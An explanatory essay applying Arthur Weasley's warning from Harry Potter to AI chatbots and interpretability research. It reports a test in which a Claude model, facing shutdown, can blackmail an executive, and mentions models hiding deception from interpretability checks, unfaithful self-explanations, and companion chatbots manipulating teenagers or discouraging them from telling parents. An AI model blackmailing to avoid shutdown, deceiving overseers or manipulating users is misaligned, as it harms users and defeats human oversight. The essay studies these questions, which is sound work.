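# Arthur Weasley's warning about things that think for themselves, and its use about AI

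## What the line says and what it was about

Arthur Weasley's warning is a line of dialogue from *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* (1998), the second of J.K. Rowling's seven novels about a boy at a school for wizards. Arthur, a minor government official and the father of Harry's best friend Ron, scolds his daughter for trusting a cursed book that could think but whose brain she could not see. People now apply the line to artificial intelligence, both to programs that hold conversations and to software whose workings nobody can follow.

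The scene comes in the last chapter. Harry has just brought eleven-year-old Ginny Weasley up from a hidden chamber beneath the school, Hogwarts, where she nearly died. They go to Professor McGonagall's office, where she is waiting with Ginny's parents and the headmaster, Albus Dumbledore. Harry puts a ruined diary on the desk and tells his story. At first he leaves out the diary's role, because he cannot prove that it made Ginny do what she did. Then Dumbledore asks how the dark wizard Lord Voldemort managed to enchant her, and Ginny confesses that she has been writing in the diary all year.

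Her father is flabbergasted. He asks whether he has taught her anything and what he has "always told" her. "Never trust anything that can think for itself", he says, "if you can't see where it keeps its brain?" Harry Potter Lexicon's *Dobby's Reward*, a chapter guide on a fan reference site, transcribes the line with a question mark. Most people who quote it drop the question mark, and Shmoop's *Education Quotes in Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, a study guide, prints a full stop. With the question mark, Arthur sounds more like a frightened parent prompting a child to recite a rule she has heard many times than a man laying down a principle. Harry Potter Lexicon's *Never trust anything that can think for itself…* compares his tone to that of a parent who has said a million times not to talk to strangers. Arthur goes on to ask why she didn't show the diary to him or her mother, which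 is the practical half of his advice and is often left out when people quote him.

### How the diary worked

The diary had belonged to Tom Riddle, a Hogwarts pupil fifty years earlier who later took the name Lord Voldemort. Its pages were blank. Lucius Malfoy, an enemy of Arthur's, slipped it into one of Ginny's schoolbooks. When she wrote in it, whatever the book preserved of Riddle at sixteen wrote back.

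Ginny was lonely in her first year, and Riddle was kind to her. She told him that her brothers teased her, that her robes and books were secondhand, and that Harry would never like her. Riddle sympathised, so she told him more, and by the story's magic her confidences made him stronger. Shmoop's *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets Chapter 17 Summary* describes how he made friends with her, gained power over her and, once he was strong enough, began pouring some of his own secrets and soul back into her. He then used her to kill the school's roosters, paint threats on the walls and set a basilisk, a monstrous snake, on four students and a cat. She had no memory of doing these things.

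The gaps in her memory finally made Ginny suspicious of the diary. She threw it away, and Harry picked it up. She was horrified to see him with it and stole it back to protect him, which put her back under Riddle's control. He made her write her own farewell on a wall and go down to the chamber, where she weakened as he took on a body outside the book. Harry drove a basilisk fang through the pages, Riddle disappeared, and Ginny woke up.

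Rowling said in an interview with Renton (2001), *The story behind the Potter legend*, that the idea came from her sister, who kept a diary and dreaded that somebody would read it. This suggested to Rowling "a diary that is itself against you".

Riddle deceived Harry differently. Harry was curious about the diary rather than lonely, and his friends took some precautions. Hermione tried a spell for invisible ink, and then a Revealer, a sort of red eraser that brings up hidden writing. The friends also checked Riddle's background and found nothing suspicious, only his name on an old medal and on a list of Head Boys. Harry Potter Lexicon's *The Very Secret Diary* records both of Hermione's attempts and the background check.

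When Harry wrote in the diary, Riddle answered politely. He confirmed that someone had opened the Chamber of Secrets in his day and that a monster had killed a student. He said that he had caught the culprit, and he offered to show Harry. Harry fell into the page and watched Hogwarts as it had been fifty years before. He saw the headmaster tell Riddle that the school might close, and then saw Riddle wait in the dungeons and confront a huge boy with a box. The boy was Hagrid, now the school's gamekeeper and Harry's friend, and he was hiding a giant spider, which he swore had never killed anyone. Harry came out of the diary believing that Hagrid had opened the chamber.

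The memory was real, as far as the novel lets us judge. Hagrid did have the spider, and Riddle did turn him in. But Riddle had opened the chamber himself, and the killer was his basilisk. LitCharts' *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, another study guide, calls the memory very clear but no more reliable than a rumour, because it comes from a biased perspective. If anything, that is too gentle. A rumour gets garbled as it passes between people, whereas Riddle chose which evening to show and where to stop. Harry got a view from inside the thing that was talking to him, which sounds like what Arthur would have wanted, but it left him more wrong than before.

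The diary was a horcrux, an object in which a wizard hides part of his soul so that he can survive the death of his body. Nobody in McGonagall's office mentions horcruxes, and Arthur says only that the diary was clearly full of Dark Magic. Readers learn what it was four books later, in *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* (2005). Dumbledore says there that Harry's description had made him almost sure the diary held a piece of soul, since a mere memory ought not to act and think for itself (quoted in Harry Potter Lexicon's *Diary of Tom Riddle*). Dumbledore may therefore have guessed early from the diary's behaviour, but Arthur shows no sign of having done so. Word on Fire's *Horcruxes, Artificial Intelligence, and the Last Supper* (2024) describes Arthur as talking to Ginny about a horcrux, but that is hindsight and makes his warning look better informed than it was.

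### What seeing the brain would be for

The warning is fairly modest if read as a rule. Arthur says not to trust a thing that can think for itself if you can't see where it keeps its brain. He does not say that you should trust it if you can see its brain, though it is easy to read him that way.

Riddle is a good counterexample in the novel to that stronger rule. As a schoolboy he had his brain in his head like anyone else, and people were still wrong to trust him. He was a prefect, the school expelled Hagrid on his word, and by his own account only Dumbledore seemed to think Hagrid innocent. Arthur also doesn't say that things which can't think are safe. He had told Ron about a confiscated book that burned its readers' eyes out, and a book can presumably do that without thinking.

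Shmoop finds the rule completely puzzling and asks why being able to see a brain should matter to trust. The answer depends on what one hopes to learn by looking, and "see where it keeps its brain" could mean at least three things.

Read literally, the line is about where the thinking happens. The diary's thinking happened in the book, or in something attached to it, and knowing that would not have made Ginny any safer. The location did matter for stopping Riddle, because Harry had to know what to stab.

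Arthur might instead mean that you should know who is behind the thing. Rowling's remarks suggest this reading. In a 2003 conversation, excerpted in Harry Potter Lexicon's *Interview with Steve Kloves and J.K. Rowling*, she called the diary a really frightening object and likened it to an internet chat room, where you type your deepest thoughts and "you don't know who is answering you", though she had never been in one when she wrote the book. This is probably the most natural reading of the warning, but knowing a name is not enough to satisfy it. Ginny and Harry both knew Riddle's name, and Harry had even looked it up and found a model pupil, but neither knew that Riddle was Voldemort or had any idea what he wanted.

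The last possibility is that you should know how the thing works. If Ginny had known that the diary grew stronger when people confided in it and used that strength to take them over, she would surely have stopped writing. This knowledge would have helped her most, but it was also the hardest to get. Hermione's tests revealed nothing, and Ginny learned what the diary could do only from its effects on her.

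Rowling never specifies which of these Arthur means, and it would be odd if she did. The idea of an object keeping its brain somewhere is partly a joke, and she said in the same 2003 conversation that she had never set out to teach anyone anything.

### The rule in use

Harry is the only character who later tries to apply the warning. In the next novel, *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, Ron's twin brothers Fred and George give him the Marauder's Map, a piece of parchment that shows everyone in Hogwarts as a moving, labelled dot. They had stolen it from a cabinet of dangerous confiscated objects. Harry is thrilled, but then he remembers what Mr Weasley said. According to LitCharts' *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, he reasons that he isn't using the map for anything too bad, and he takes a secret passage to the village sweetshop.

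This is a poor argument, since Ginny wasn't using the diary for anything bad either. LitCharts offers better reasons for Harry to trust the map: many people had handled it, the twins had used it and chosen to pass it on, and four people had made it rather than one. The twins' experience is some evidence that the map was safe, as they had used it for years without coming to harm. The number of makers is weaker evidence, because Harry knew them only by nicknames, and one of them, Peter Pettigrew, had betrayed Harry's parents to Voldemort. The map turned out to be harmless in itself, but Harry couldn't have known that when he set off.

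The Sorting Hat is a harder case for Arthur, because it was lying on the desk while he spoke. The hat assigns every new pupil to one of the school's four houses. Rowling writes in *The Sorting Hat* that it contains the intelligence of the school's four founders, talks through a rip near its brim and can look into its wearer's head. Nobody can see where it keeps its brain, but the whole school relies on it. The school has reasons to do so, since legend names the wizards who enchanted the hat and it has made remarkably few errors over many centuries. Rowling adds that the hat is notorious for never admitting a mistake, so it is not a reliable source on its own record. The pupils' reliance on it doesn't show that they trust it, because nobody offers them an alternative.

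Arthur also bought an old Ford Anglia, took it apart, and put it back together so that it could fly. Earlier in *Chamber of Secrets*, Harry and Ron crash it into a tree at Hogwarts, and the car throws them out with their luggage and drives off into the forest. Months later, it carries the boys to safety when giant spiders are closing in on them. Harry Potter Lexicon's *Flying Ford Anglia* describes it as still roaming the forest like a wild animal. Nothing suggests that Arthur meant to give the car a will of its own, and it surprised him even though he had handled every part of it.

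So the rule is right about the diary, but following it elsewhere would have left Harry much worse off. Without the map, he would have missed a trip to the village. Without the car, he would not have escaped the spiders, and without the Sorting Hat, he would not have had the sword with which he killed the basilisk. A wizard could hardly follow Arthur's advice strictly even at Arthur's house, where a mirror shouts at Harry to tuck his shirt in. Harry Potter Lexicon's *Is A Regurgitating Toilet Sentient?* (2019) points out that a child who grew up among such things would find it hard to remember to beware of them outside the home.

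Ginny was that child, and although her father had "always told" her the rule, it did not protect her. One explanation in the Lexicon's commentary is that the warning sounded paranoid coming from Arthur, whose job was dealing with bewitched everyday objects such as biting teakettles. Ginny, sobbing, explains that she found the diary inside one of the books her mother had bought her and thought someone had left it there and forgotten about it. She seems not to have realized that the rule applied to the diary until Riddle already had a hold on her.

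Several writers have since compared the diary with chatbots, as Mind Matters' *Ginny Weasley Teaches Us About the Danger of AI Chatbots for Children* does, and readers need a few terms to follow them. A chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots today use a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. These numbers are called weights, and there are often billions of them. People often call neural networks black boxes, meaning that they can observe the inputs and outputs without understanding how the network gets from one to the other. Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its insides.

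## The warning applied to chatbots that people confide in

Chatbots are an obvious target for the warning, since people write to them and they write back. Two essays quote Arthur's warning in full and apply it to chatbots. Both focus more on the risks of confiding in chatbots than on their hidden workings.

Word on Fire, Bishop Robert Barron's Catholic media organisation, published the earlier essay on 31 July 2024. The essayist was listening to the Harry Potter audiobooks when Arthur's line brought to mind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The essayist argues that the more you tell ChatGPT, the better it can fit its answers to what you want, and the more you use it, the easier it becomes to rely on. Ginny came to rely on the diary in much the same way during her year with it.

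The essayist connects the diary to ChatGPT by reading the warning as a question about who is behind the object, where there is "something—or rather someone". But the essayist denies that anything demonic is behind ChatGPT, doesn't say who is, and never mentions OpenAI. So the essay moves from whom we trust to what we give away, and asks whether we are pouring too much of our souls into AI. It answers theologically that what people create should resemble Jesus giving himself whole in the Eucharist so that others may live, rather than Voldemort splitting his soul so that he would not die. The question about confiding can be separated from the theology, but it isn't quite Arthur's question, because people can confide in a program without believing its replies, or believe them without telling it anything personal.

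Jonathan Swindell's February 2026 essay, written for parents, is more practical. It appeared in Mind Matters, the news site of the Walter Bradley Center, which writes about AI from the view that human beings are exceptional. Swindell, a PhD student at Baylor University, argues that children are still learning self-control and how to deal with people who see the world differently, and that a companion that affirms whatever they bring to it is bad for both. He says parents should therefore teach children to be sceptical of artificial friends and to know that "many people and groups seek to influence them" through the technology. This argument also depends on reading the warning as being about who is behind the thing, though Swindell, unlike the Word on Fire essayist, holds that someone is behind it.

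The novel is awkward support for teaching scepticism, though, because Arthur had taught it to Ginny and she trusted the diary anyway. Swindell also quotes Arthur's question about why Ginny didn't show her parents the diary, which supports his case better than the rule does. He has little faith in parental controls because he thinks children can easily get around them and parents may become complacent. If he is right, a lot depends on whether the child will show someone the conversation.

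### The diary without the warning

Other writers cite Tom Riddle's diary without mentioning Arthur. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, uses it to argue against the claim that chatting with AI is no different from keeping a journal. The Cannon Online's *Dear Diary* credits the argument to the foundation's Hannah Bruck. A longer version in The Cannon Online says that a diary doesn't talk back, whereas a chatbot asks follow-up questions, adapts its tone and can start nudging the user. One of its examples is a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose after repeatedly asking a chatbot how to combine drugs. The chatbot refused at first, but later gave him detailed and even enthusiastic replies. The article argues that people should stop thinking of chatbots as harmless notebooks, but it doesn't call for a ban on AI.

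In July 2026 a developer, Maxime Rivest, turned a reMarkable tablet, a device for handwritten notes, into a version of Tom Riddle's diary. Android Authority's *This reMarkable Paper Pro mod turns the E-Ink tablet into Tom Riddle's* (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's model Fable 5 to write the software. You write on the page and pause, and your words fade. The software sends a picture of the page to a language model that can read images, and about a second later a reply begins to appear in cursive, then fades as well.

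In *AI jest jak magia z Harry'ego Pottera. Ta czarna i zła* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, Piotr Grabiec thinks it would be hard to find a better metaphor for AI. He writes that the metaphor turns dystopian if soulless corporations take the Dark Lord's place and ordinary internet users take the pupils' place: an object that seems wonderful at first comes to prey on what we feed it.

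The tablet is also a rare case where the warning is useful if taken literally. Rivest's software can send the page to OpenAI, to another company's service or to a computer in the owner's home. An owner who wants to keep a confession private has good reason to ask where the brain is, but a child who picks up somebody else's tablet has no way to tell, because the page looks the same in each case.

### The evidence behind the worry

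Teenagers confide in chatbots. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. The survey asked about AI companions, meaning chatbots for personal conversation rather than tasks. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% had tried one, and that about a third of those users had taken something important or serious to a companion instead of a person. Michael Robb, who presented the survey, adds that a quarter of users had shared personal information.

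The study that Swindell cites came out the same spring. Common Sense Media carried it out with Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford, and Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced that companions pose an "unacceptable" risk to anyone under 18. Testers posed as teenagers on three platforms, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), the report on Character.AI, they opened accounts for invented users, some aged 14 or 17, and tried to draw out kinds of harmful behaviour that earlier researchers had catalogued, such as manipulation, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm.

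In text, Character.AI refused many of the prompts from teen accounts, and most companions at first steered talk of violence in a better direction. In voice mode, some testers found that the safeguards seemed to be gone. One companion supported an invented 14-year-old's decision to drop out of school. *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025), an interview with Brainstorm's founder, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, describes another exchange. A tester who had just mentioned hearing voices proposed going off into the woods, and the companion replied that it sounded like an adventure.

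The testers were trying to get bad answers, so their results show that a teenager could get them, but not how often a teenager who wasn't looking for them would. The report on Character.AI mostly gives examples rather than rates.

Swindell also applies the study a little too broadly by naming ChatGPT alongside Character.AI. The testers were assessing companion chatbots, and Common Sense Media suggested that a standard assistant might be less risky to confide in. But people confide in standard assistants too. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, went from using ChatGPT for homework to confiding in it, according to the lawsuit his parents filed in August 2025.

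Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT itself "High Risk" that October. A year later its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, lowered the rating to "Unacceptable" in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features and restrictions that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers judged necessary, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, despite OpenAI's new rules against this.

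The results on parental alerts matter most for Swindell's argument. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, without triggering an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that the system responds to accumulated history rather than to how serious a message is, which would make it useless the first time a teenager confides in the chatbot. OpenAI objects, in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Either explanation would fit the lack of alerts on new accounts and the alerts on old ones. OpenAI and other technology companies help fund Common Sense Media, so it is hard to say in which direction the funding might bias its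 findings.

A week after that assessment, on 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection laws. All but Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how it operates (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

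The behavior alleged in Arizona's suit is the closest to the diary's. The suit alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), it added that users under 18 need a parent's permission, that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures do little to answer the suits, because a teenager can use ChatGPT for homework and also confide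 in it, and an average gives little information about the few who talk to it for hours. The states have so far only made allegations, and Fortune points out that these may all concern events before the August launch.

### What carries over from the diary

Chatbots resemble the diary in several respects. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just written, which is Bruck's point about notebooks. Many teenagers tell chatbots things they don't tell people, and their parents often don't know. Common Sense Media observed that many parents had never heard of companion products and assumed their children only used programs like ChatGPT.

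It is harder to find a counterpart to Riddle himself. He was one person with one purpose, and he chose what to tell Ginny in order to serve it. Nothing in the tests or the news reports of the suits shows that a chatbot has a plan for a particular child. If anything, the tests suggest the opposite. When testers asked companions to insult them without holding back, almost all of them did. When a distressed user changed the subject, the companions did too. They mostly followed their users rather than leading them as Riddle led Ginny, so they went along with a child who was already heading toward harm. The student who asked about drugs seems to fit this pattern, since the idea was his and the chatbot gave in.

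There were exceptions. One companion chatbot questioned whether an invented 17-year-old really cared about it, which is manipulative. But anyone can write a character on Character.AI, so a user may have deliberately created a jealous boyfriend.

The neural networks behind chatbots tend to give users the answers they prefer, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on human feedback strengthens this tendency, because people give higher ratings to responses that match their own views. Companion apps then keep collecting such ratings from each user. This explains the agreeableness without a hidden mind or anyone wishing the child harm.

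This leaves the company as the nearest thing to a villain, and Grabiec's metaphor works best here. Common Sense Media calls the company the "third actor" in a conversation that seems to have only two, and notes that it would go out of business if users stopped coming back. However, this motive is no secret, and a company, unlike Voldemort, has reason to worry about ending up in court if it harms its customers. The philosopher Seth Lazar, quoted in the assessment, describes something closer to Riddle. Whoever runs a companion can change its personality and objectives by changing its instructions, long after the user has come to trust it.

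### What a child would need to know

A view inside the neural network would probably not have helped a child in any of these cases. When an invented 14-year-old asked a companion whether it ever dreamed about her, it replied that it did, quite often. She could not have learned how to interpret that answer by looking at billions of weights. Even specialists have trouble identifying what causes the harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes two researchers who found a correlation between companion use and poor well-being among vulnerable people, and who are still studying which features of the conversations might explain it.

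Children often already know the simple facts about a chatbot, and even understanding what a neural network is probably wouldn't stop a child from falling in love with one. Every Character.AI chat had a line at the bottom telling users that this was AI and to treat everything it said as fiction, but even testers looking for problems stopped noticing it. Companions also said many times that they were not human, although on every test account they claimed at other times to be real. Vasan told Sanford that children know companions are fantasy, but that they still "really feel like friends".

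Knowing who runs the chatbot and what it is built to encourage seems likely to help more than seeing its inner workings. A girl who knows that the company benefits when she comes back, and that training rewards agreement, has a reason to discount the chatbot's support when she tells it she is leaving school. She might then ask somebody else. The fact about training is, in a sense, knowledge of how the chatbot works, but she can learn it without looking inside.

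Arthur's rule may still not be enough to protect a lonely child, so his question about showing the diary to a parent is a better guide here. But showing a parent has drawbacks too. Common Sense Media acknowledges that a companion can be a safe place to raise things that a teenager isn't ready to discuss with family, or has nobody to discuss with. In one test, the invented user said that her father had locked her in her room. The companion answered like an angry friend and threatened "extreme measures" against him. A child in that situation needs an adult other than her father to see the conversation.

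## The warning applied to neural networks that nobody fully understands

How the diary worked was the hardest thing to find out about it, and the warning can also apply to how AI works. Becoming the Muse's *Of Flawed Intelligence*, a blog post from June 2026, quotes the warning and then the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. The essayist thinks the warning might as well be about AI, since AI is "like a magical black box" that takes in a prompt and somehow completes the task.

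Clarke's remark doesn't help the argument much. It is about how a technology looks to people who don't understand it, but most people trust their phones without understanding them, and are mostly right to. Neural networks are different because even the people who make them don't understand them in detail. The essayist doesn't make this point, and soon turns to creative work, where the more immediate threat is another person who uses AI faster and with fewer scruples, and seeing inside the program wouldn't help with that.

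AI researchers share Arthur's worry about hidden workings, but there is no good evidence that they quote him when they discuss it. They usually say "black box" instead. So far, the people who apply his line to AI seem to be essayists.

### Reading every number

Suppose someone downloads Llama 3.1 8B, a language model (a neural network that produces text) whose maker, Meta, has published its weights. She asks it which month comes six months after August, and it answers February. She knows where it keeps its brain, which is a file of about eight billion weights on her laptop. She can read any of them, though reading them all at one a second would take about 250 years. She can also record every intermediate number the program computes on the way to its answer.

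She can't tell from any of this why it answered February. The weights have no labels, and each is just a number that the program multiplies by another number. In principle she could redo the whole calculation by hand, but she would learn only that the arithmetic produces February.

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that neural networks are only kind of a black box. Researchers can see all the numbers, he said, but "We just don't know what any of it means." He still considers this access an enormous advantage over neuroscience, because researchers can easily rerun a neural network with one small thing changed, which nobody can do with a human brain. For example, a researcher can ask which sport Babe Ruth played, but feed one chunk of the network the numbers it would have had for Michael Jordan. If the answer changes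 to basketball, that chunk probably holds the fact about Jordan.

Most users of AI don't have this access, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their main models. The companies' own engineers have better tools, but they are in much the same position as the woman with the laptop. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training a model to growing a plant, because a company sets the conditions for growth but doesn't design the structure that results. Looking at the network's individual units, which researchers call neurons, doesn't help much. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses combinations of neurons to represent them, and most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things.

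### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic have found a partial way around the jumble. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024.

They first built a more readable stand-in for Haiku by training a second network to reproduce what Haiku's neurons compute. The second network uses 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any time. A feature is usually easier to name than a neuron. If the passages that activate a feature are all about Texas, the researchers label it "Texas". For a given prompt, they then worked out how strongly the active features affected one another and the answer, dropped the connections that hardly mattered, and grouped similar features by hand. This gave them a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

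The diagram describes the stand-in, so they had to check it against Haiku itself. They suppressed or swapped features in Haiku to see whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento.

For 36 + 59, Haiku correctly answered 95, and the diagram showed two routes running in parallel. In the approximate route, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other route dealt only with the last digits, using something like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

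The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as when Haiku filled in the year of an article from volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects Haiku's predictions and isn't just a label attached to the stand-in.

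Tracing of this kind often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The stand-in doesn't match Haiku exactly, and the mismatches appear in the diagrams as nodes that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain the part of the network that moves information from one word to another, so it can show what Haiku did with a piece of information but not why Haiku retrieved it.

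The method is also slow. When it works, a trained person usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture, and each diagram covers only one step of output, roughly one word. A chatbot may produce hundreds of words in one reply.

### Asking the model instead

The researchers also asked the model how it got its answer, which is much quicker than tracing the computation. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features active as before.

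Haiku's explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but Haiku doesn't seem to have used it. Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9, but the tracing showed no carrying, though it misses too much to rule carrying out completely. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do them as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method. Like the memory Riddle showed Harry, Haiku's explanation is convincing and misleading, though nobody seems to have meant it to mislead.

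Sarkar (2024) had already argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such answers aren't explanations. When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the model runs again and produces text that reads like a justification but doesn't come from an inspection of the earlier run. Sarkar's cautionary example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were and that they appeared in reputable legal databases. The lawyers were asking ChatGPT to confirm its answer rather than explain it, but the mistake is similar because they treated a second output as a check on the first.

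Sarkar's argument that a model's self-explanation can't reflect what happened inside it holds only if the model has no access to that information when it writes the explanation. More recent work suggests that the model sometimes does have access.

### Newer views inside

By May 2026, researchers could have told the woman with the laptop quite a lot about her answer. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February. It does the addition in one layer and uses the same machinery for ordinary sums and days of the week.

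Llama represents each number as a set of positions on several circles, rather like the hands of several clocks. Each circle records the remainder after dividing by some number. So 17 sits at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5, at 7 on the circle for 10 and at 17 on the circle for 100. To add 8 and 6, Llama does a small sum on each circle separately:

- On the circle for 2, 0 + 0 = 0.
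- On the circle for 5, 3 + 1 = 4.
- On the circle for 10, 8 + 6 = 14, which wraps around to 4.

These results fit 4 and 24 just as well as 14, so Llama also needs the circle for 100. Goodfire thinks this large circle is too imprecise to separate neighbouring numbers reliably, which would explain why the smaller circles are useful. If so, Llama does something close to what Haiku did with 36 and 59, combining a rough size with exact information about the last digit. Encouragingly, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) had found a related pattern in three mid-sized models, which represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched along a line.

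Still, the researchers call their account of Llama "compelling, but incomplete", and they pushed the circles to many times their natural strength to show that they affect the answer. That account covers only small sums, for which people already know the right answers and several good methods, and nobody has a comparable account of how a model decides what to tell a distressed teenager.

In July 2026, Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a method for finding the things inside Claude, the company's main model, that Claude could put into words. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the numbers at one layer would affect the model's chance of producing each word, immediately or later on, and average this over a thousand texts. This gives them, for every word in the vocabulary, an internal pattern that makes the model more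 likely to use that word at some point. They can then list the words whose patterns are active while Claude works.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives examples. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8 without mentioning spiders, but "spider" was on the list. When they swapped the spider pattern for the ant pattern, Claude answered 6. They also asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The list showed soccer, but after they replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

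The rugby result shows that Sarkar was too pessimistic about at least some self-reports, since this one depended on what was happening inside Claude. But the patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity in the network and cover only a few dozen concepts at a time. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. So Claude can report on a small part of its processing and has much less access to the rest. Haiku's addition routes may belong to the part a model can't report on, which would explain its story about carrying the 1, but that is a guess about an older model.

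In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude plays an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in this test, so anyone judging it only by its behaviour would have concluded that it passed. But the new method's list included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail.

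This is about the best support for the warning from interpretability research, but the method would miss a lot. It picks up only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and nobody knows what determines which concepts become active. Nanda has reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, so they don't seem to be specific to Claude. But according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a 2026 review of recent papers, Anthropic's researchers concede that well-practised misbehaviour might never show up in the patterns they read, so a model that lied out of habit could go undetected.

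### How much to expect from looking

Amodei thinks it is basically unacceptable for humanity to remain ignorant of how the most powerful AI systems work. He argues that because nobody designed these systems in detail, nobody can confidently predict what they will do or rule out that training has taught them to deceive. Testing their behaviour is of limited help, and he compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

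He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of catching many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years, but he feared that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more interpretability researchers, and for export controls on chips to give them more time. He didn't want governments to mandate scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

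Anthropic's target was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. One exercise gave Amodei some grounds for optimism. A team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, while Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Lindsey and colleagues, writing at Anthropic the same year, warned that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

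Nanda is less hopeful. He once wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but by the time he spoke to Wiblin he thought this ambition was probably dead. He now expects interpretability to be useful but not decisive, and wants to combine it with other imperfect safeguards. He rejects the idea that we can never trust neural networks unless we interpret them, and that once we have, we can be confident they won't deceive us. That idea is very nearly Arthur's warning plus the stronger rule that people read into it. Wiblin suggested one reason for doubt in the interview: even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the rest.

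Researchers can also misread what they see. Nanda's example is a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, so it looked as though they had found a stored fact and replaced it. Later work suggested that the edit had only overridden the original fact without removing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer Rome. Nanda still thinks the experiment taught researchers something, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who believes they have removed knowledge of biological weapons from a model.

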